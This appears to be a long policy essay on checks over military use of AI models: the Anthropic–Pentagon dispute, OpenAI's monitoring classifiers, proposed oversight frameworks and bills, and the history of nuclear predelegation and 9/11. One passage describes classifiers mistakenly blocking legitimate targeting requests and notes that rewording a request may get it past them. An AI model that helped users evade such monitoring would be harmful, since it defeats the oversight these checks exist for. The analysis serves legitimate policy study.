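Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump team livid about Dario Amodei’s principled stand* that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and passed it to the Pentagon. Anthropic's spokesperson told her that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the Pentagon. The spokesperson said it had also not discussed this with industry partners, or expressed concerns to them, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That wording does not rule out that a technical discussion took place.

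Michael, by contrast, listed the inquiry in his memorandum supporting the designation as the last of several steps that had made Anthropic a threat. He wrote that its leaders had "questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, and that the contract clearly permitted the use. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability to do the task, the task's legality or morality, or something else. Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter (2026) note in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* that a federal appeals court in Washington has since upheld a parallel designation. The judges therefore disagree about how reasonable the Pentagon's distrust was.

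Even the contract's meaning is disputed. Gioino reports that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" uses ("kinetic" is the military's word for physical force). She concludes that any direct part in the raid's gunfire would probably have broken the terms. Michael thought the contract plainly allowed the use. Both could be right about the wording, because the answer depends on what Claude did that night, and summarising reports for a planner is very different from directing fire.

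Anthropic stopped nothing, but the inquiry suggests that fixed limits don't remove the need for discussion. A developer that cannot see how customers use its model has to ask to find out whether they kept to the terms. With no agreed way of asking, a question to a contractor looked to the Pentagon like the start of a refusal. A planner who fears losing the model at the next renewal may then read every ambiguous clause cautiously, giving the developer influence it never asked for. A contract could prevent much of this by specifying who may ask about past operations, through which office, and that the model stays available while questions are being resolved.

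### A missile, its launcher and a mixed swarm

An invented clause based on Amodei's definition bars the armed force from using the model to select and engage targets without a human decision, except to intercept a missile in flight. A looser version, borrowing the spokesman's phrase, makes an exception for "missile defence and similar uses". The table applies both to an attack in which nobody approves the individual targets.

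| Target | Exception for intercepting a missile in flight | Exception for missile defence and similar uses |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming missile | Permitted | Permitted |
| Launcher and its crew | Forbidden | Unclear |
| Uncrewed drones in a swarm | Unclear | Probably permitted |
| Crewed aircraft in the same swarm | Forbidden | Unclear |

Incoming missiles are a fairly easy case. Michael told Pirate Wires about weapons in orbit that would shoot down hypersonic missiles, and either exception would cover them, since it doesn't matter where the interceptor is based. A drafter might still want to specify what happens in the minute after launch, when a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like an attack.

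The launcher is a truck on enemy soil, with six people around it loading a second missile. If an officer approves the strike, the ban doesn't apply, because Anthropic objects only to weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. That covers many launcher strikes, since an officer often has a minute to look at the picture. Without an officer's approval, the narrow exception clearly doesn't cover the strike, because a truck is not a missile in flight. The looser exception is open to dispute, because an air-defence commander could reasonably say that destroying the launcher is the surest missile defence, while a company lawyer could call the strike an attack. Michael rejected that distinction in an email to Amodei that The Next Web quotes.

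In the last case, 200 drones are approaching a base at night, and two crewed helicopters are flying among them to direct the attack. A drone built to crash into its target is hardly different from a slow missile. One that drops a bomb and flies home is harder to call a missile, though stopping it is surely a "similar use". By Michael's own account, Anthropic was willing to make an exception for a drone swarm. The helicopters differ because they carry people, and an error could kill the crew of a rescue flight that had strayed into the area.

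An officer might approve the whole engagement at once by telling the system to shoot at everything in a block of sky for three minutes. It is unclear under both versions whether that counts as a human decision about the targets. Better wording of the exception wouldn't help, because the ban itself is unclear on this point.

Anthropic's looser phrase, "similar uses," permits more, so it would have spared the Pentagon many requests for exceptions, but it would also have led to more arguments about what counts as similar. A drafter can reduce both the requests and the arguments by listing cases, though no list will include every mixture of drones, aircraft and people.

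### Who should settle the unclear cases

The contract could let the commander at the base interpret the clause, fire on the swarm without waiting for an answer, and explain the decision in a report within, say, three days. But the commander judges their own case while under attack, and few people in that position will read an unclear clause against themselves. If the helicopter turns out to be a rescue flight, the report comes too late for its crew. Reporting helps mainly with the next attack, because the parties to the contract can rewrite the clause or the developer can correct a fault in the model.

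A stricter contract would forbid any use that it doesn't clearly permit. That makes the answer easy to find at three in the morning, and it protects the helicopter crew from a model's mistake. It could also leave a useful system idle while the drones hit the barracks. The harm would depend on the base's other defenses, because the contract forbids only this model, and the base's crew may still fire older automated guns or use another supplier's system. With no alternative, a commander would probably break the contract, and a limit is poorly suited to emergencies if everyone expects that to happen.

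The commander could ask the developer, which is the arrangement Michael says Anthropic described in December. The one advantage of asking is that the people who drafted the limit may know best what they meant by it. But the swarm arrives in minutes, too soon for a useful call. Asking would also turn a limit fixed in advance into a veto over an operation, which Anthropic disclaims in its proposed clause. There might be time to call about the launcher if it will not be ready to fire for two hours, but the commander could stay within the limit more simply by having an officer approve the strike.

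The best default probably depends on whether the target has people in it. For missiles and uncrewed drones, the commander should decide and report later, since a delay could kill people and a mistaken shot usually destroys only a machine. For launchers, helicopters and anything else with a crew, automatic fire should be forbidden unless the contract clearly permits it, and an officer should make the decision. In the mixed swarm, the system could engage the drones at once and hold fire on the helicopters until someone approved. This only works if the model can tell a helicopter from a drone in the dark, and the military has to confirm that by testing long before the attack.

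Reporting after the fact also works only if someone who receives the report can act on it. Anthropic's cleared staff could in principle have read a report on a classified operation, since Lin notes that the company obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. But a developer that disagrees with how the commander interpreted the limit can only protest, sue or decline to renew its contract. If the report goes only to the commander's superiors, they may share the commander's interest in a generous interpretation, and the limit may weaken a little with each emergency.

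## The case for a continuing check, by the developer or by a public body

A limit set in advance works only if the people it binds apply it honestly, and few outsiders can tell whether they do on a classified network. Some critics of the Pentagon therefore want someone outside the chain of command to monitor how the military uses a model and have some way to stop misuse as it happens.

This year's war with Iran showed how fast military use of AI can be. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer swore in a court filing that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to work that sent more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. On the first day of the war, an American strike killed 120 schoolchildren. Nobody has publicly blamed AI for the strike, and recent reporting suggests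 that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. But The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part, he said he didn't know.

### The argument for a live second consent

No leading developer publicly claims a right to approve individual operations. Anthropic offered to disclaim it, Google signed it away, and OpenAI wanted no say over particular lawful actions. Writers who would give developers that right are also hard to find. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, comes fairly close when it calls the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses reckless and argues that war needs as much human agency as possible. But that argument doesn't require a role for developers, since military officers can also supply human agency.

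The best premise for live consent comes from O'Keefe (2026), who uses it in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* to defend a different proposal. He points out that soldiers and civil servants restrain a government because they have their own duty to obey the law and good reason to fear breaking it. An AI system has no such fear. If ten analysts once had to cooperate to build a target list and a model now does it for one officer, nine people who might have objected are gone. A dual-key system, with the second key held outside the chain of command, would restore one person who could object. A developer's engineer might suit that role because no general can block the engineer's promotion.

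In other ways the engineer would be badly placed to give consent. At the pace of the Iran strikes, they would have to decide on about 20 targets an hour without seeing the intelligence behind any of them, and would probably approve nearly everything. Their employer also wants the contract renewed, so they may be no harder to pressure than a colonel. Live consent makes more sense for rare uses that allow hours for a decision, such as searching Americans' phone records to find a sabotage team, and a judge seems better suited than an engineer to decide those.

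### What OpenAI agreed with the Pentagon

The existing arrangement closest to a continuing check is the deal OpenAI reached on 27 February, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic ran out. The company published parts of it the next day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) rules out three uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

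The military can use OpenAI's models only through the cloud and can't run copies on devices such as drones. OpenAI runs a *safety stack* around the models, made up of filters, monitoring and classifiers (programs that flag requests or answers that seem to break a rule). The company keeps "full discretion" over this stack and says it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. It also provides security-cleared engineers to help the government and says cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop".

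The contract allows "all lawful purposes". It forbids using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) notes that Hegseth's January memorandum apparently dropped a requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI says later changes can't weaken the ban because the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". But the memorandum came out seven weeks before the contract, so if it did loosen the policy, OpenAI may have locked in the looser version.

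OpenAI announced new wording on 2 March, after what Lawfare, a site about law and national security, describes as a backlash. The military may not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and the ban covers deliberate tracking with purchased data, such as the location and browsing records in Amodei's example. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The ban doesn't address Anthropic's other worry, that a model might collect more about Americans than its user intended, because that collection wouldn't be deliberate.

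OpenAI's monitoring is better than notice because the company can look for itself instead of relying on the military to report. "In the loop" usually means that a person must approve something before it happens, but nothing in the published text requires an officer to ask the researchers or wait for them, so their role amounts to giving advice that the officer may never seek. The Intercept found that the contract also lets OpenAI send engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. An engineer there might well notice misuse, though their job is to help the staff use the product.

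OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government breaks the terms, but that would come too late for the operation in question. Only the classifiers could work as a veto, and the published text doesn't make clear whether they block forbidden requests or only flag them to OpenAI. The contract's "System Oversight" section might, but the government blacked it out. Blocking would give OpenAI the kind of power over operations that Anthropic offered to disclaim. OpenAI can also update its classifiers, so it could start blocking a new kind of request without asking the Pentagon.

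The Pentagon accepted this just after refusing Anthropic's two bans, which is puzzling. *OpenAI Reaches Classified AI Deployment Deal With DOW* (Smith, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the department "agrees with these principles". The department may have cared more that OpenAI tied its limit on weapons to law and department policy, which the department's own lawyers interpret.

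### If a classifier blocks a request during an attack

Suppose an enemy has fired one salvo of missiles and will fire another in 20 minutes. A planner asks OpenAI's model to rank 40 vehicles in satellite images by how likely each is to be a launcher. An officer will approve every strike, so the contract allows this. But a classifier misclassifies the request as an attempt to automate targeting and blocks it.

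The planner can reword the request, try another supplier's model or have analysts go through the images by hand. Rewording may well work. That would help here, but it also means the block would do little to stop an officer intent on misusing the model. The planner could also look for OpenAI's engineer. The published terms don't specify whether the engineer may lift the block, how quickly, or what happens if nobody answers. Google must adjust its filters when the government asks, but OpenAI has published no such promise. The planner would be asking a company for permission in the middle of an attack, roughly what Michael swore Anthropic had wanted.

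Even rare mistaken blocks can matter. If planners had sent ten requests for each of the 2,000 targets in Iran, a classifier that wrongly blocked one request in a thousand would have stopped 20 legitimate ones in four days. The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) calls the Pentagon's punishment of Anthropic excessive but the Pentagon's worry about built-in restrictions legitimate, because such controls miss the context of a request. A contract could reduce the risk by having classifiers block suspect requests in ordinary times and only flag them once a commander has declared an emergency. OpenAI's staff would read the flagged requests afterwards, and there would be a record if a commander declared emergencies too freely.

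### Turner's criticism and his alternative

Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind researcher who complained that Google's April deal gave Google no veto and set only aspirational limits, said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He called the result "Shameful." According to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*, he thought OpenAI's terms were weak too, but that OpenAI had at least "offered a fig leaf".

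Turner then resigned. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he adds that Google claims to weigh a project's benefits against its harms but can't do so without knowing what the military does with the model. He writes that the government isn't going to call Google to say it used Gemini to bomb people.

Google's spokesperson told Axios that the company remains committed to a "consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". That mostly repeats the wording Turner objects to. The government replies with the argument Michael made in February, that no company may add its own policies to the laws Congress has passed. This is a fair answer to a company that wants to choose the limits, but it doesn't explain why nobody outside the department should check whether the department keeps to limits it has already signed.

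Turner's own proposal, in *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, would give the developer a role well short of a veto over operations. The developer would monitor any use connected with targeting or surveillance, keep cleared staff close to it, and be able to suspend a customer within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. A neutral auditor whom both sides accept would verify compliance. A review body of seven senior staff would judge contracts but could not block them. If the chief executive overruled it, the company would have to count the decision in a yearly report to its AI employees.

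The Framework handles the mixed swarm better than either version of the missile exception. It lets a system fire automatically at weapons and uncrewed vehicles already in flight towards the people or places the system protects. Launchers and crewed helicopters are not exempt, so a person must make a real judgement about each one. The Framework also answers Asaro's worry about five-second approvals, because a system that produces recommendations too fast for anyone to evaluate fails the standard even if someone approves them all.

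At the rate of the Iran strikes, a force could hit 1,500 targets in the 72 hours Turner specifies. He also allows the company to restrict only some functions if a full suspension would endanger troops. His check therefore addresses a pattern of misuse over days, and no officer has to wait for it. But planners would still have to prepare for losing the model in the middle of a campaign because a company suspected misuse.

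The proposal also needs a company willing to adopt it. Turner sent it to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Turner says they did not give him an assessment before Google signed. He concludes that "society cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". He wrote the Framework so that a company could retire it once Congress passes binding standards at least as strong.

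### Moving the check to Congress

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, argues for legislation in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, published in Lawfare four days before the missile story broke. He objects that a defence secretary and a chief executive were haggling over rules that belong to the public. He agrees with the Pentagon that a supplier shouldn't choose the military's missions, and thinks people shouldn't judge that principle only by whether they trust this administration. A future president might need to drop xAI, for example, if the company refused to let its model support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

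He predicted that if Anthropic stood firm, the government would get unrestricted AI from someone else, and by May seven other firms had signed. A statute would bind the department whichever supplier it used. It would also change what "lawful" means in every contract. Google's contract allows "any lawful government purpose," so if Congress banned a use, the contract would stop covering it the day the ban took effect.

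A Lawfare column interprets Michael's remark about what Congress has passed as an admission that Congress should decide. Congress had decided very little for a long time, and CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* says that by 27 February lawmakers seemed to have contributed only a letter from four senators urging the two sides to keep negotiating.

O'Keefe doubts that general rules would be enough, because Congress can't foresee every choice that goes into building and using an AI system. He proposes that Congress ban AI by default from a list of sensitive government functions. To use a system for one of them, the president would send Congress a detailed description, with test results and safeguards, and Congress would approve that system by passing a law. This second consent wouldn't delay an operation, because Congress would give it before anyone used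 the system. O'Keefe's candidates for the list include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home, but not missile defence.

He accepts that gridlock is a reasonable objection and suggests giving Congress its own office of AI experts, some with security clearances. The speed of AI development may be a bigger obstacle. O'Keefe would let Congress approve some kinds of modification in advance, but a newly trained model is more than a modification. Hegseth wants soldiers to have new models within 30 days of release, and Congress rarely passes anything that quickly.

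### The bills before Congress

Senators introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026, which Just Security compares. They differ most in how they treat exceptions. Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, from monitoring people in the United States, and from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The defence secretary could waive the ban on lethal force in "extraordinary circumstances" if the system made no more errors than a human operator. Chris Coons and Jack Reed's bill would exempt some weapons from review if the defence department notified Congress and Congress didn't object. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would let the department delay telling Congress about some high-risk systems when disclosure could endanger national security.

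If a missile were 90 seconds away, nobody could obtain a waiver or wait for Congress to object, so the department would have to settle such exceptions beforehand. The bills would then work much like contract limits agreed in advance, except that elected officials would write the limits.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of this into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Section 1647 would require commanders to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it from using force, and would create a repository of AI failures. The committee's bill keeps Slotkin's three bans but drops the waiver. The looser House version would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents (Section 1502) and require the department to update its directive on autonomous weapons (Section 1524).

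By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the 2027 defense authorization bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). As of early December, no agreed text appears to be public. Just Security expects some of the safeguards to survive House-Senate negotiations. Its comparison mentions no duty to notify or consult a developer in any of the bills.

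Without a waiver, the Senate's ban on autonomous killing depends heavily on what counts as "appropriate" human judgement. According to Axios, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a measurable minimum, a "five-second rule" that would give a person time to think before approving an AI weapon's action. An operator facing a single missile 90 seconds away could spare five seconds. But if the rule applied separately to each of 200 drones, one operator would need nearly 17 minutes. Any such rule would need an exemption like Turner's, and somebody would have to check that commanders didn't use it too broadly.

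### A company, Congress or an independent official

That person could be an official inside government but outside the chain of command. This idea is less developed than the others, although Turner's neutral auditor and O'Keefe's office of experts each include part of it. The table is based on the assumption that Congress gives the official staff with security clearances, a duty desk and a legal right to see how each command uses each supplier's model.

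| | Developer | Congress | Independent official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Instant for a classifier, minutes or more for a person | Weeks to years | Minutes to hours |
| Legitimacy | Weak, since voters can't remove its managers | Strong | Fairly strong, if the Senate confirms the official |
| Expertise | Deep on its own model, thin on military operations | Thin without its own experts | Slow to build, but covers every supplier |
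| Access to secrets | At most what its cleared staff can see | Broad for some committees, often after the event | Broad, if the law guarantees it |

The developer has more expertise than a public body, but it also has a conflict of interest. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that AI companies forecast risks with little evidence and emphasise the dangers that suit them. An official who tested several companies' models would have less reason to judge any of them too favourably.

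The official's independence would be difficult to protect. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general, so a fixed term might not protect an official who displeased the White House. Giving the official power to block military orders would also invite a constitutional challenge, because the president is commander in chief. A power to pause a use, which the defence secretary could overrule in writing, would avoid most of that trouble. The secretary would have to tell the relevant committees of Congress about the override within days. Turner's count of overrides is similar, but it goes to a company's employees.

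The search of phone records before an attack on a naval base is a good test, since the analysts have six hours. Turner's Framework would require a judge's approval for each American whose records the model analysed, with no exception for national security, and nobody could get thousands of approvals in that time. The law on foreign intelligence surveillance is more flexible, because in an emergency the attorney general can authorise surveillance at once and apply to a court within seven days. An independent official could follow that model. A duty lawyer would read the analysts' request within the hour, then clear it, narrow it or pause it. If the secretary overruled a pause, Congress would know who had made the decision. If drones were minutes from a barracks, the official would not intervene but would read the logs afterwards.

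## Whether there is time to ask: the history of authority given in advance

Whether someone outside the chain of command can serve as a check depends on how quickly they can answer. To consult a developer, an officer has to reach an engineer who knows the model over a secure line, and they have to verify each other's identity. The officer then has to explain the problem and the engineer has to think about it, so five minutes would be quick for the whole exchange.

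The table compares that call with four kinds of crisis. The 90-second figure comes from Michael, and an intercontinental missile's flight time is usually rounded to half an hour. The other figures are rough guesses.

| Crisis | Time available | To detect and confirm | To act | Left for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic missile | 90 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Intercontinental missile | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
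| Planned strike | 6 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Long crisis | 5 days | 1 day | 1 day | 3 days |

A five-minute call would not fit into the hypersonic missile's 90 seconds even if detection and action took no time, so the guesses don't matter in that case. The officer probably can't make much of a decision in 30 seconds either. In podcast remarks that SecurityWeek reported, Michael said a human operator might not be able to "discriminate with their own eyes" what they were shooting at.

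They matter a lot for the intercontinental missile. If confirming the attack and intercepting the missile took 13 minutes each, only four minutes would be left, which is too short for the call. Even if there were enough time, the call would take up half of what the president, the defence secretary and the commander also need for talking. It might also leave the defenders no time for a second shot if the first interceptor missed. The call that the Washington Post's source attributed to Amodei would have been useless against Michael's hypersonic missile and a poor plan even against this slower one.

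A planned strike leaves plenty of time to call the developer. So does a crisis lasting days, though most of the decisions within it are made quickly. A five-minute call about each of the 2,000 targets in Iran would have taken almost 167 hours, and the strikes took 96, but a single call beforehand about the tasks the model does badly would have taken five minutes.

### Nuclear weapons that could not wait for the president

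American officials faced the same shortage of time in the 1950s, when the person they had to consult was the president. The armed forces then had to obtain some of their nuclear weapons from the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body. In a letter to President Eisenhower, the defence secretary warned that a practice alert in June 1955 had shown there could be "serious delays" in authorising the transfer. The department was worried because these delays could occur even when no attack had disrupted the officials responsible (Department of Defense, 1956).

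Until 1956, the military needed the president's explicit approval to use a nuclear weapon, even one it already held, according to the National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010). In February 1955, a panel of scientists and engineers led by James Killian, the president of MIT, advised Eisenhower that there might be no time to get this approval once radar had detected Soviet bombers. The panel recommended giving the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" in air defence. Eisenhower gave that authority on 18 April 1956, more than eight months before the air force declared its nuclear air-to-air rocket ready for use.

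General Earle Partridge, who commanded the continental air defences, explained the arrangement to a magazine in 1957. Asked whether he would have to wire Washington first, he said no, but added that his people would probably be "on the phone talking to people when the thing went off". Those calls would have notified people rather than consulted them. A developer could be notified in the same way during a missile attack, although it is hard to see what it would do with the news before the attack was over.

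### From air defence to retaliation

On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, analysed it the following year in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*. The authorisation added defence against attack from the sea, defence of American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. None of this could take effect until the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and the president approved them, which took until late 1959.

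*Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)* (Wellerstein, 2020) summarises a draft from February 1957 that would have let a commander use nuclear weapons if he could not get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time for one. Under the draft, he could not use them against minor attacks, could use only as many as he needed, and had to report to the president immediately afterwards.

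Eisenhower worried about how far down the ranks this authority would go. In June 1958 he said that giving it to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a rapid response might require more delegation. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes Eisenhower repeatedly tightening the wording so that nobody would assume the authority by accident. Notes published by the National Security Archive show that in December 1958 he did not want it to reach officers such as the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval. His 1957 authorisation had allowed for extending it to that level.

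The finished instructions named the attacks that could trigger them, including a submarine launching missiles at the United States, an air attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad where such forces were stationed, and a nuclear attack on the United States. The heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command were among those with the authority. In 1958 Eisenhower had wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each was to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. The existence of the instructions became public only in the early 1980s.

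The authority was also temporary. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, which passed the instructions to Strategic Air Command, made it "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or someone acting for him. Retaliation would normally be on the president's order.

Deciding what a commander should infer from silence was harder. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and to use them all. If they all failed, he could assume that the United States had been attacked. He also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A duty to consult a developer would need its own rule for silence, one that allowed for the ordinary reasons a company doesn't answer.

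Lay's analysis shows how hard it was to write the triggers clearly. The August 1958 draft allowed a commander defending against an attack to strike "all elements of the attacking forces", including those inside Soviet bloc territory. Lay pointed out that, with long-range weapons, this might amount to retaliation. An exception for missile defence raises much the same question about striking a launcher on enemy soil. The draft also let commanders assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft belonged to the Soviet bloc, and Lay wondered whether it might come from a Middle Eastern country instead. Two departments and a president found such cases hard to settle over two years, so a contract between the Pentagon and a developer is unlikely to settle them all.

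### When commanders still had to call

By 1964 the rules for using nuclear weapons distinguished between emergencies in a way that bears directly on a developer's role. National security adviser Bundy (1964) explained them to President Johnson in *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons*. Commanders could use nuclear weapons without calling the president against a nuclear attack from the air or space, or an imminent missile attack from the sea, if the delay would make the attack impossible to prevent. Their weapons would hit only military targets in the air or at sea.

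Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, commanders had to make "every effort" to reach the president. They also had to do so after a major assault on American forces abroad, but a commander could stop trying if he would otherwise lose his command. Bundy traced the difference to Eisenhower's belief that a decision to use nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces.

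A shortage of time therefore removed the duty to call only in some cases. Retaliation might also be urgent, but it would kill millions of people and could not stop the missiles that had already landed. The exemption covered uses that were both urgent and comparatively limited in their effects. Using a model to sort missiles from decoys seems to meet both conditions, but using one to pick people to kill does not, even if the commander wants a list within minutes.

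Leaders could also narrow the authority during a crisis. In October 1962, when the United States feared an attack by Soviet bombers based in Cuba, the Joint Chiefs told air defence forces around Florida to use only conventional weapons. General John Gerhart, who ran North American air defence, objected that most of his Nike-Hercules missile units had no conventional warheads. The chiefs kept the restriction but allowed nuclear weapons if events elsewhere pointed to a wider attack.

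The historian Christopher Bright found that top officials had not realised how heavily the air defences relied on nuclear weapons. A general in the war room learned that 34 missile sites across the country had two conventional warheads each. The unit on its way to Florida happened to carry 72 conventional missiles, so it could follow the restriction. Anyone who withdraws permission for a weapon during a crisis, whether a general or a developer, needs to know what the force would use instead.

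### The orders Johnson changed

Advance authority can also go badly wrong. The worst known example is a set of orders, code-named Furtherance, for senior commanders to follow if an attack had killed the president or nobody could find him. Johnson approved an updated version in March 1964. According to the White House's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), Defense Secretary Clark Clifford told him on 14 October 1968 that the orders required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the United States came under attack.

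The orders made no exception for a small or accidental attack, or for one launched by only one of the two countries. They also required a nuclear reply to a conventional attack. Clifford proposed letting commanders respond in a limited way against the country responsible, and answering conventional attacks with conventional weapons. He also wanted to replace the single set of instructions with two documents. Walt Rostow, by then the national security adviser, supported the changes and told Johnson, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs at the meeting agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

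Burr (2012) notes in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* that the record does not show why nobody had made these changes earlier. Bundy's 1964 summary for the president described retaliation against the Soviet Union and did not mention China. Either the orders changed afterwards or the summary left out a country that the president's commanders were supposed to destroy.

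This is a serious argument against relying entirely on advance instructions. In a live conversation, someone might have asked what China had done. Orders in a safe can stay wrong for years, especially if few people are allowed to read them. Permission to use an AI model in an emergency could go out of date much faster, because the model may change several times a year.

Feaver and Geers write that the United States reportedly planned in 1976 to revoke some or all of the nuclear authority it had given in advance. The public still doesn't know whether any of that authority remains in effect.

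### Why the case is strongest for defence

Feaver and Geers argue that giving authority in advance keeps the force usable if an attack kills the president or cuts communications. It also keeps the force's actions lawful, because the commander is following instructions the president has already given. They think the alternatives are worse. The legal line of succession runs through officials whom one attack might kill together, and few of the survivors would be ready to manage a nuclear war. If command passed automatically to the next senior officer, the courts might object. Communications might also fail and return several times, leaving more than one person acting as president. Advance instructions can be as narrow as the president wants, and they cost almost nothing compared with communications that could survive any attack.

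Feaver and Geers worry mainly about human nature. General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Civilian leaders might have preferred to wait, or even to accept military losses to keep a war from growing. Precise conditions on advance authority may not cover the crisis that actually happens, while loose ones give officers more freedom than anyone wants them to have with nuclear weapons. Control should return to the president once communications are restored, but Feaver and Geers doubt this would be easy in a fast-moving crisis.

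They find the case for giving authority in advance much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear air-defence missiles. These can be used only during a very short period, so waiting is more likely to make them useless. An unauthorised shot may also do less harm, since it would explode mainly in American and Canadian airspace, while an offensive weapon would explode on enemy territory and greatly increase the pressure to escalate. But the harm would not be negligible, as Eisenhower recognised when he considered what such weapons might do to allied countries.

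Cyber attacks leave even less time. They often do their damage before a commander can collect evidence, let alone prepare a response, so Feaver and Geers suggest that defenders may need authority to respond automatically. Software might discard malicious traffic at once, even if no one knows who sent it. Striking back could harm bystanders, because the attacker may be hiding behind a computer that also serves a hospital. But a counterattack usually takes a good deal of planning, which leaves time for someone to approve it.

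Cyber defence also suggests an answer to Michael's objection that nobody can list every future emergency. Feaver and Geers note that security experts, who can't predict individual attacks either, prepare for broad categories of attack. A contract could do the same by permitting automated defence against uncrewed weapons in general instead of naming each type. It would still need revision because the technology changes so quickly, and Feaver and Geers expect the same of rules for cyber weapons.

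A fast-moving crisis doesn't always justify giving authority in advance. Most cyber attacks do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, and defenders can sometimes reverse the effects. If waiting would do little harm, the power to act without asking may not be worth the risk.

### Asking for permission on 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 show the risk of requiring air defenders to get permission during an attack. Under the rules then in force, civil aviation officials had to ask the Pentagon's command centre for help with a hijacked aircraft. The centre then needed approval from the defence secretary's office before it could pass the request down the chain of command at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence organisation. The 9/11 Commission's *Improvising a Homeland Defense*, a staff statement, found that these rules presumed there would be time to follow them.

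NORAD's northeast sector learned of the first hijacking at 8:38, nine minutes before the aircraft hit the World Trade Center, which was the longest warning the military had of any of the four hijackings. The sector commander phoned his superior, General Larry Arnold, who told him to launch the fighters and said they would "get permission later". The fighters were in the air at 8:53. Arnold's decision fits Mowshowitz's prediction that officers in a real emergency will act first and ask afterwards, but he was only launching aircraft. The officers waited for permission to shoot down an airliner, which was a much graver step.

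The 9/11 Commission reconstructed how the order to shoot travelled later that morning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania, but the White House believes it is still flying towards Washington |
| 10:10 | Pilots over Washington hear that they have "negative clearance to shoot" |
| 10:10 to 10:15 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to engage the aircraft |
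| 10:18 | Cheney calls President George W. Bush, who confirms the order |
| 10:31 | Arnold has the order sent out on NORAD's messaging system, and the northeast sector learns of it |
| 10:39 | Cheney tells Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, wrongly, that the pilots have the order |
| 10:42 | Fighters start taking off from Andrews Air Force Base with permission to shoot at the lead pilot's discretion |

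Cheney decided in about the time a batter takes to decide to swing, according to his chief of staff. The order then took at least another 16 minutes to reach the northeast sector, and the NORAD pilots over Washington never received it. The sector commander didn't pass it on because he was unsure what it implied, and two of his officers didn't know how the pilots should carry it out.

The Commission estimated that United 93 would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if its passengers had not fought back. NORAD would have had between 6 and 16 minutes to find the plane, obtain permission and get the order to the pilots, who would then have had to verify the order and intercept the plane. NORAD officials insisted that they would have stopped it, but the Commission wrote that it was "not so sure."

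A fast answer from a developer would therefore not be enough. An engineer might decide in a second, but the answer would still have to pass through a headquarters to a crew that knew what to do with it. Rehearsal could shorten the process, and the air defenders in 2001 had never trained for an attack of this kind. But a developer's approval would be needed in addition to the military's own, so the message could stall at more points.

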